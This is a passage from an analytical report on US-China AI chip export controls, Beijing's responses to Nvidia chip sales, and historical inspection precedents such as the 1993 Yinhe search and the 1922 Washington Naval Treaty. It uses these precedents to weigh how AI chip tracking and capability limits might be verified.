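Russia's weak position may also have changed what Putin says about AI. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2026 he recalled that remark but argued that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. The new view suits a country that has lost access to the best chips. *The Kremlin*, a 2026 analysis by the Indian think tank Gateway House, counts 38 Russian AI companies and notes that many skilled people have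 left since the war began.

Putin also said at the conference that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its main AI models (RT's *Путин* (2026)). He was speaking about Russian developers, not a treaty, but the principle would leave little room for foreign testers. A limit on how powerful models may be would restrict Russia little for now, because its own models are well below the level of the leading American and Chinese ones. Russia would lose more from inspection, as it would have in 1955. Inspectors could discover how few advanced chips it has, and how it obtained them despite the sanctions.

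## Export controls on AI chips sold to China

Washington changes the rules on what Nvidia may sell in China without asking Beijing to agree, just as Western governments cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips without asking Moscow. Chinese leaders do not have to sign an export control, so nobody can accuse them of signing a new Treaty of Nanjing. But buying weakened chips, relying on a supplier that may stop selling and not retaliating can all look like submission, so a memory of foreign coercion could still affect how Beijing responds.

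### The controls in November 2026

The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), the rules that autumn barred Nvidia from selling Chinese buyers the B300, a data-centre chip from its newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia needed a licence to sell them the older H200, and the department reviewed each application and attached conditions. Chinese companies could still buy the RTX Pro 5500, a card Nvidia designed for powerful desktop computers instead of the large clusters that train leading models.

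The November 2026 rule on renting computing power in third countries applies once a data centre provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must count linked data centres together, and that the rule applies even where American chips are a small part of a foreign-made machine. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

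A new US rule added licence requirements for five other countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule also formally removed most of the Biden administration's ranking of countries, which had limited chip exports to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

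### The H20 sale, July to September 2025

In April 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, because it feared that the Chinese military would use it. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that it would soon resume sales because the Trump administration had signalled that it would grant licences.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the decision on CNBC the next day. "We don't sell them our best stuff", he said, nor the second or third best, and he ranked the H20 fourth. He reasoned that the Chinese could build their own chips, so America should stay one step ahead to keep them buying. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* quotes his next remark: "You want to sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology. Lutnick also linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth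 magnets, according to Newsio (2025). China dominates the supply of these magnets, so the sales were probably a concession Beijing had won, although Lutnick described them as a way to make Chinese developers dependent on America.

Chinese regulators acted within a week, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Citing security, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders. It did so through "window guidance", an informal instruction without a published order. On 31 July it summoned Nvidia over fears that the chips could be tracked and switched off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

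On 10 August 2025 news came out that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in return for export licences (The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*). Chinese customers would have been paying Washington indirectly for a deliberately weakened chip. Two days later, Wu and Olcott (2025), in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, reported that the industry ministry and other regulators were asking companies why they needed Nvidia's H20 when Chinese alternatives existed.

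The Financial Times reported the leaders' anger around 20 August. It described the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, as working together after Lutnick's remarks. The planning agency had asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, while the internet regulator wanted them to wait until a national-security review was over. Companies that ignored the internet regulator risked large fines.

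Nearly every report of the anger goes back to this one article and its unnamed sources. The pressure on companies is better established, since Bloomberg also reported it and the internet regulator announced the summons on its website. The historian Chris Miller observed in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* that Trump's reversal looked like a straightforward win for China, yet Beijing seemed hesitant to accept it.

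### Why "addicted" recalls opium

In the Tom's Hardware article on the leaders' reaction, Jowi Morales linked the word "addicted" to the Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to legalise the drug and took territory. In both cases a foreign seller would profit from customers who could not stop buying. Morales simplifies the history, because many Chinese people already used opium before the first war, and China legalised it only with the second. But a Chinese listener who learned at school that the century of humiliation began with British opium would hardly need the link explained.

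The comparison is also weak because British merchants sold opium against the wishes of a government trying to keep it out, whereas Beijing had complained for years that Washington would not sell it enough chips. The parallel became closer only after Lutnick spoke, when an American official was promoting the chips and Chinese regulators were discouraging their use.

Chinese leaders could have taken offence without thinking of opium, because it is insulting to be told that one's country deserves the fourth-best chip. If some of them did draw the analogy, Khong's theory predicts they would have concluded that the seller meant harm and that they should refuse. But Lutnick's literal words supported the same conclusion, since he had said on television that the purpose of the sale was to keep Chinese developers dependent.

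### The chips that came later

In September 2025 China's internet regulator asked ByteDance, Baidu and others to stop testing another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. The request came days after Beijing found Nvidia in breach of its antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

Late in 2025 President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. No Chinese chip matched the H200 for training models, particularly when the H200 was used with Nvidia's software. Beijing still kept its companies from buying it for months. In July it told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, fewer than 200,000 in total. Feng reports that each company would have to explain why a Chinese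 chip would not meet its needs. The same month Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington's licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. According to unnamed Reuters sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Over a year, the shortage had roughly tripled the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s, to more than 6 million yuan.

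Companies turned to the chips they could get, and by October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion. Total Chinese orders had passed six million cards. Nvidia warned that customers might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share even lower.

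| Nvidia chip | Washington's decision | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Block in April 2025, permission in July 2025 | Regulators told large companies to stop ordering it |
| RTX Pro 6000D | None against it; Nvidia built it to comply with the rules | Regulators told companies to stop testing it |
| H200 | Ban until late 2025, then case-by-case licences | Small deliveries from August 2026, with about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong |
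| RTX Pro 5500 | None against it; it complies with the rules | Companies ordered over six million and will receive few |
| Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B300 | Ban | Blackwell servers sell unofficially for more than 20 million yuan each |

This sequence weakens the simplest argument from material interest, that Beijing refused a weak chip and accepted a strong one. Beijing loosened its policy only slightly when the chip improved, and most of the better chips never entered China.

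### Insult, dependence or support for Chinese makers

If the insult was Beijing's main reason, regulators should have acted soon after 15 July, concentrated on the H20, and eased off as the remark faded from attention. Only the timing fits well, and it is ambiguous, since a campaign against American chips was already under way, according to Tom's Hardware. That campaign included a requirement that data centres buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers. Regulators discouraged a different chip in September and were still holding back the H200 sixteen months after the interview. Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times report, relays a source's view that the remarks gave officials one more reason to push Chinese chips. That modest role fits the later events better than the headlines of August 2025.

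Beijing behaved like a government that feared dependence. It limited quantities even of good chips, was strictest about sensitive uses, and kept the limits in place whatever Americans said on television. Its warnings about the H20 were strongest for government and national-security work, and its approvals for the H200 covered a fraction of what companies wanted. The fear was reasonable, since Washington had stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025 and restarted them three months later. The orders for millions of RTX Pro 5500s are consistent with this explanation because they show what the companies want, and Beijing may not let all those cards in. Nvidia may also be unable to make that many.

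A government protecting Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers would adopt nearly the same policy as one worried mainly about dependence, but the two would treat training differently. The protectionist government would admit foreign chips only where no Chinese product could do the job. The government worried about dependence would be most anxious about training, because needing Nvidia to build its leading models would leave the country exposed where it matters most. In July 2026 Beijing let companies buy H200s for training and asked them to use Chinese processors for running finished models, which is the easier task. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed, delaying the project. The exception for training suggests that Beijing was reserving for its own chipmakers the sales they could fill.

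It could also mean that need outweighed fear. Beijing's response to a good chip from a third country would help show whether it is afraid of Washington or protecting Huawei, since it would welcome the chip only in the first case. However, American rules cover many foreign chips made with American technology, so Beijing may never get that choice.

The refusals may also have been a bargaining move. A month after the US permitted H20 sales, Nvidia was reportedly developing a stronger chip for China, and Engadget suggested that Beijing's discouragement of the H20 might be part of the reason. Trump offered the H200 within months. Refusing the H20 may have helped China get this better offer, although Nvidia was also lobbying hard in Washington and China had leverage through its hold over rare earths. But Beijing did not take the H200s once it could have them, so better terms were not its only aim.

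Memory matters in the last two explanations only through the lesson that the backward will be beaten, which makes self-reliance seem urgent. Self-reliance would probably seem urgent without that lesson. The United States in 2022 and the European Union in 2023 passed laws to subsidise domestic chip factories, although neither has a history like China's century of humiliation.

### The "stranglehold" and Huawei

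It is easier to see how the controls have shaped the memory of foreign coercion than how that memory has shaped chip policy. The Chinese word *kabozi* means gripping someone by the neck and is usually translated as "stranglehold". In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. *Kabozi* then became a common name for any technology that foreigners could cut off. That spring and summer the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran a series on 35 such technologies, from chipmaking machines to aircraft engines. The word suits the official history because, unlike a neutral phrase such as "supply risk", it presents dependence as something an enemy does to China.

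China's story of American coercion comes from the treatment of Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and now AI chips. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, the founder's daughter, at the request of the United States. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on a list of firms that need a licence to receive American technology, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. Huawei lost its supply from Taiwan's TSMC, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Meng returned to China that September after a deal with American prosecutors, and state television showed her plane landing in Shenzhen, where a crowd was waiting.

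The recovery came in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China at the time, and internet users made mock advertisements with her as the phone's spokeswoman. Indian space scientists tell a story about technology denial with the same plot, in which foreigners withhold something and the country builds it alone. The phone also added a victory to the older Chinese story, in which the rescue had until then depended on the Party.

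People in China don't need textbooks or museums to remember these events, as they do for the wars of the nineteenth century. Anyone there who owned a Huawei phone in 2019 could follow them as they happened. American officials who want the Chinese to forget the treaty ports therefore also have to deal with more recent memories, and each new control adds to them.

It is less certain how much ordinary people mind. Huawei's share of phone sales in China rose from about a quarter in 2018 to more than a third in 2019, the year the United States put the company on its Entity List. Patriotic buying may explain the rise, but Huawei had also turned its marketing towards home after losing Google's apps abroad. The nearest survey is Yue's study of the trade war, in which concern for China's reputation at first far outweighed economic losses. Yue asked about bargaining over trade, so the results can't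 show whether people would object to a leader who bought weakened chips. People would also need to know about the purchases, and the pressure on Alibaba and ByteDance was informal and reported mostly in foreign newspapers.

### Holding back, and China's own controls

On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington released the remote-access rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The following day Xi broke almost fifty years of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, where he greeted him with a hug. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing blames divisions inside the American administration for the latest curbs and so has reason to stay close to the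 president. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after Xi and Trump met.

If the public punished any sign of submission, it was dangerous for Xi to embrace an American president that week. He evidently judged that he could, and the Chinese account of the talks presented them as a success. He also kept some leverage, because China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce was to last until 10 January. Restraint that a government can end on a known date is much easier to defend at home than a permanent concession.

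Beijing had also begun to write export controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could face restrictions, as could some with world-leading abilities. At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are that large.

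The draft is narrower than the American controls in some ways. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use the model over the internet. It would exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Officials described the list as routine and aimed at no particular country, and justified it on grounds of national security, preventing misuse and human control over AI. American officials also cite national security to justify their own controls, and Guo had accused them of stretching the term.

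Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) shows how the state press reconciles the two positions. The analysts it interviewed said that China used to import technology and now also exports it, so it needs rules like those of the United States, the European Union and Japan. The trade scholar Cui Fan said that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the control list would stop them from "cherry-picking" its best work. The article presents China as both an ordinary technological power and a victim defending itself, so officials have an answer to whatever complaint a foreign government makes.

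Countries that buy from both powers may find the distinction hard to see. If the draft takes effect, an Indonesian or Brazilian company will have to wait for Beijing's permission before running a restricted Chinese model on its own machines. Since November, the seller of the Nvidia chips for those machines has needed Washington's permission.

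## Inspecting and tracking AI chips in China

American licences set the terms on which Nvidia may sell a chip but do not show where it is a year later. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would face a larger version of this problem, because it would need to know which chips the other had and how they were being used. A government can find out by sending inspectors or by building monitoring into the chips. China has some experience of both. In 1993 it let foreigners search one of its ships over a suspicion that proved false, and in 2025 it summoned Nvidia over tracking that American lawmakers had only proposed.

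### What a check would involve

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how the two governments could check each other if either was willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. In the simplest method, which needs no new technology, each country declares its data centres and the chips in them, inspectors check that a random sample of those chips is there, and cameras then show whether anyone moves the chips.

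Location verification would do part of this job remotely. A chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and the round-trip delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it and cannot be in Shenzhen. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably too easy for a determined state to break into, and expected a secure version to take at least two years.

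Knowing where the chips are does not show whether someone is using them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors could ask an operator for a log of its work and rerun part of that work, but only in a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would be less intrusive. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. That is enough to run a finished chatbot but not to join a large training run. Auditors could also test a developer's models and interview its staff.

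| Method | What inspectors want to learn | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | How many chips each site has | The site's layout and security, and any smuggled chips |
| Location verification | Roughly where each chip is | Which regions, and perhaps which bases, have many chips |
| Rerunning past work | Whether the operator's log is true | Code, training data and methods |
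| Slower connections | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Little about the software |
| Audits of developers | What a model can do and how its developer controls it | Unreleased products and security weaknesses |

Developers can also split a training run between sites, which makes every method more intrusive. Twenty data centres with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000, and each of the twenty would use only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors would therefore have to visit fairly small sites, possibly including military ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. If governments needed an agreement urgently, before the technology was ready, it would depend most on letting foreign inspectors into these sites.

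A count of the AI chips in China would also show how many Nvidia chips had entered the country despite the export controls. That could expose weakness, as aerial photographs of the Soviet Union would have done in 1955.

### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies reported that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship that had left Dalian in north-eastern China on 15 July, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. They named thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. John Tkacik, who ran China analysis in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the report "solid gold". *Spy vs Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) includes extracts from his account.

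Washington first asked Beijing privately to call the ship home. Beijing replied that the chemicals were not on board. In early August it made the dispute public and accused the Americans of "bullying". The Independent's *US cargo threat* quoted Secretary of State Warren Christopher as saying, "We're determined to inspect the ship". American warships and planes followed the Yinhe, and several Gulf states refused to let it dock. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) reported that these states apparently wanted to stay out of the quarrel, though other accounts attribute the refusals to American pressure. The crew of 28 waited at sea for more than three weeks, and a supply vessel brought them food and water.

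The United States had no legal right to board a ship on the high seas, so it needed China's consent. President Jiang Zemin denied the accusation to visiting American congressmen, and China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai, according to The Independent. The governments settled on the Saudi port of Dammam, with Saudi officials in charge. American spokesmen avoided calling the arrangement a "deal", apparently because Beijing held that its shipping was not open to negotiation.

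Tkacik remembered about 23 CIA staff at the port, a large Chinese delegation and much ceremony. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. Inspectors then searched the other containers, about 600 in all, and found none of the chemicals. Representatives of the three governments signed a certificate saying so on 4 September.

The Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. A senior official told the newspaper that it did not matter whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because the point was to show that the United States would act.

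The next day Beijing demanded a public apology and $13 million, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop". Washington never apologised. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* gave two other reasons for China's anger. The first was that Washington had recently imposed sanctions over missile parts that China had allegedly sold to Pakistan. Chinese officials now argued that the intelligence about the missiles could be wrong too, as it had been about the ship. The second was Beijing's bid to host the 2000 Olympics, which the International Olympic Committee was due to decide on 23 September. Beijing lost to Sydney by two votes.

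Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had left China and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. Others suspected a trick. Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* quotes James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, as saying that the Americans "fell right into their trap", but nobody produced evidence of a trap. In 1994 Hua Di, a researcher at Stanford, offered a more ordinary explanation, that the chemicals had appeared on an early cargo list before Chinese customs stopped them. Tkacik misremembers some details, such as placing the ship in Jakarta in late August, when it was already waiting near the Gulf.

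### How China remembers it

Tkacik recalled that after the Yinhe incident, Chinese officials cited it whenever Americans presented secret intelligence about Chinese weapons sales. Scher and Thiergart list national intelligence among the ways to find undeclared data centres, and Beijing could respond to a report of a hidden one in the same way, by reminding the world of the Yinhe's toys and ballpoint pens.

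Chinese media say that the United States cut off the GPS signal around the Yinhe so that it lost its way, and that this persuaded China to build its own navigation system, BeiDou. The Los Angeles Times reports of the standoff and search do not mention a GPS cutoff. A study by Harvard's Belfer Center dates the start of China's work on satellite navigation to the 1980s. Some accounts attach the phrase "unforgettable humiliation" to the Yinhe, but the study traces it to a retired Chinese general describing the missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96, when China's armed forces lost track of some missiles and blamed a disruption of GPS. The two stories have merged into one about a foreign power that can switch off technology China depends on.

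Chinese memories of the Yinhe focus more on the false accusation and the lack of an apology than on the search itself. China agreed to the search, observed it and was cleared. Some hardliners and military officers thought Jiang's response was too weak, but he kept his post and continued trying to improve relations with Washington. Chinese leaders can therefore learn from the incident that AI inspections can prove China's innocence, but that the Americans may refuse to admit it afterwards.

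### Nvidia and the fear of a remote switch

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that its maker can use later. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could use them to gain remote control.

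The notice did not name the lawmakers' proposal, but Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took it to mean the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in the House of Representatives that May. It would require advanced chips to carry "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling or misuse. The bill had not moved through Congress by 1 August 2025, according to Tang, so China was objecting to a bill that had not become law. In its AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, the White House also told officials to explore location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

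That purpose did not apply to the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell in China. A tracker would mostly have confirmed that the chip was in China, although it might have shown one moving from a company to a military site. The regulator's fear of a remote switch was more serious, and research on AI verification gives some grounds for it. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that run only under a licence from an international regulator, and sealed cases that destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They warn that each government would need proof that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the safeguard.

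After the summons, lost sales were a bigger risk to Nvidia than fines. Geopolitechs calculates that the laws cited in the notice capped fines on a company at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review could do much more harm. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023 after seven weeks. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

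### Telling security from history

Any government would worry if a rival could locate or disable its computers. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. American officials who fear a hidden switch in a Chinese inverter are making the same argument that Chinese officials made about the H20, though the United States has no equivalent of China's century of humiliation.

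The Chinese notice raised only security concerns. It cited three data and cybersecurity laws and did not mention the Yinhe, although the story of the lost GPS signal would have been an obvious comparison. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. Beijing also had commercial and political reasons to discourage use of the H20, so even the security argument may have been partly a pretext.

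The security objection and the historical objection would need different remedies. If Chinese and American engineers took a tracker apart together and agreed that it could only report a chip's rough location, most of the security objection would disappear. Someone who objected because of history would still see a foreign power tracking chips inside China while nobody tracked chips in Virginia. If both countries fitted trackers, the historical objection would weaken, but a hidden switch would be as dangerous as before. An American negotiator could learn something about Beijing's reasons by offering joint testing and reciprocal tracking separately and seeing which one changed its answer.

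### The conditions of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, China and the United States were preparing talks on AI, and Chinese complaints had moved from American chips to American models. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), also written Yuyuantantian, is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. On 30 August it attacked Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It cited an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had sent users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent.

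Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the post's conditions. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The two sides would also have to jointly distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The post described American "control" of AI as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly written.

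Officials often use the account to signal policy thinking, according to Bloomberg, but a post does not commit the government to anything. The conditions left room for audits if the Americans went first and China helped write the rules. A government might bargain this way whether or not it felt humiliated. The complaint about who writes the rules is common in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong objects that the classification of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, as potentially catastrophic depends mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products.

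Chinese companies already have to pass a government security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so "the same rules" has a concrete meaning. But those assessments cover political content as well as danger, and no American government could adopt them as they stand. If Beijing insisted on identical rules, the condition would amount to a refusal. If it would accept independent audits of companies in both countries, Washington could meet the condition, though probably not in the few weeks that remained before Xi's state visit on 24 September.

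Equal rules might also burden the United States more, because it has more for inspectors to see. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly lead to a far more powerful one and threatens war. To prevent one, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is going slowly. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States, and China may also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

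They offer this as one plausible story, not a forecast. In it, Americans would be the ones explaining to voters why foreign inspectors were in their data centres, so the history of unequal treaties does not always affect AI inspections in the same way. Americans have resisted foreign inspections before. The 1998 law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

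### Inspectors China has let in

China signed that convention in January 1993, six months before the Yinhe sailed, and ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Members declare their chemical plants, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit them at short notice. Plants that handle the more sensitive industrial chemicals are told 48 hours ahead. The convention's lists include both chemicals that the United States had looked for on the ship. The organisation has inspected Chinese sites hundreds of times. Chinese officials escort the inspectors, and China may reject individual inspectors in advance.

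Refusing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention would have hurt China's chemical industry, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The memory of foreign aggression was also a reason to accept inspectors. The convention obliges a country that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory to pay for destroying them, and Japan had left large numbers in China in 1945.

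American officials have also visited Chinese companies to check what they do with sensitive American goods. The two governments settled the procedure in an exchange of letters in April 2004, which expanded an arrangement from 1998. A Chinese ministry arranges each visit and sends its own officials along. The agreement calls these end-use "visits", although the US Commerce Department usually calls them "checks". Because the agreement concerns American exports, the inspections go only one way.

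Beijing could delay these visits with few consequences until October 2022, when Washington set a timetable. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days it could lose access to American technology altogether. That December the Commerce Department took about 25 Chinese organisations off the unverified list after completing checks on them. In the survey experiments described earlier, American threats made a Chinese concession less popular, but few people would have heard of this concession. Under the decision rule, a low chance of publicity (p) meant that accepting even one-sided terms carried little political risk.

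The American audit inspections of 2022 were much more visible. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For over a decade China had refused to let it inspect auditors in China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would stop American trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk, including Alibaba.

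On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It let the board's inspectors choose which audit firms and audits to examine, see the complete papers and interview staff. China's regulator said that the terms bound both sides equally, and that Chinese officials would pass on the papers and take part in the interviews. The inspectors worked for about nine weeks that autumn, in Hong Kong instead of the mainland, and in December the board said it had obtained full access for the first time.

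Beijing protected its most sensitive companies in another way. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned firms, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. India had done something similar when it opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept them out of eight others. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be moving military and government work out of the data centres that inspectors could visit.

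In all three cases China had agreed to the terms in advance as a party to a treaty or a bilateral understanding, its officials were present, and refusing risked losses that Beijing could measure. The search of the Yinhe had these features too, with a Saudi official in charge and a ship that could not unload until China consented. The pattern should be treated with caution because China agreed in all of these cases. In July 2021 it refused the World Health Organization's plan for a second study of the origins of COVID-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A vice-minister of health said the plan showed arrogance towards science. The proposal came from an international body, but that was evidently not enough to secure China's consent when refusing carried no definite penalty and a finding against China could have been extremely damaging.

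Tracking features like those American lawmakers proposed in 2025 lacked most of what had made the earlier inspections acceptable. Congress would write the requirement alone, only the buyer's chips would be tracked, and no Chinese official would be present when they transmitted their location. Beijing lost little by refusing the weak H20, but it would lose more by refusing a tracker on the H200.

Technical researchers consider it an advantage that location verification doesn't require anyone to enter a building and may reveal only a chip's general position. For Beijing that could be a drawback, because Chinese officials could not be sure what a chip's message contained, whereas an escort can watch what an inspector looks at and object on the spot. A version closer to the precedents would send the reports to a body on which China had a seat, use hardware that Chinese engineers had tested, and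 apply to American data centres as well.

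## Ceilings on AI capability

Inspections and chip tracking are useful only if they enforce a limit, and no two governments have yet agreed on a limit for AI. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, the weapons by which they ranked one another. Britain and the United States accepted equal limits and Japan accepted a lower one, so the treaty is the clearest precedent for asking China to accept a ceiling below America's.

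### The 5:5:3 ratio

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan could have 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction. Those ships added up to more tonnage than he asked either Britain or Japan to give up.

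The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted 60. In a message he dictated for Tokyo in December 1921, he reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing money, and that only the United States could lend enough. The navy already took about a third of the national budget, and American shipyards could build far more than Japanese ones, so a treaty that held the Americans to ten ships for every six of Japan's was better than a race. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines, which made it hard for either to fight near Japan.

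Hughes knew how far Japan would compromise because American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams. In one from late November, Tokyo told the delegates that they could fall back to 60 per cent if necessary. Exaggerating the strength of feeling at home works only when the other side can't check. Herbert Yardley, who ran the American office, revealed the codebreaking in a 1931 book that sold well in Japan.

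### How the ratio became an insult

The treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy relied on planners' assumption that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender to win. At a ratio of 10:7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, which was too weak to win. At 10:6, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which on this assumption was enough to defeat Japan.

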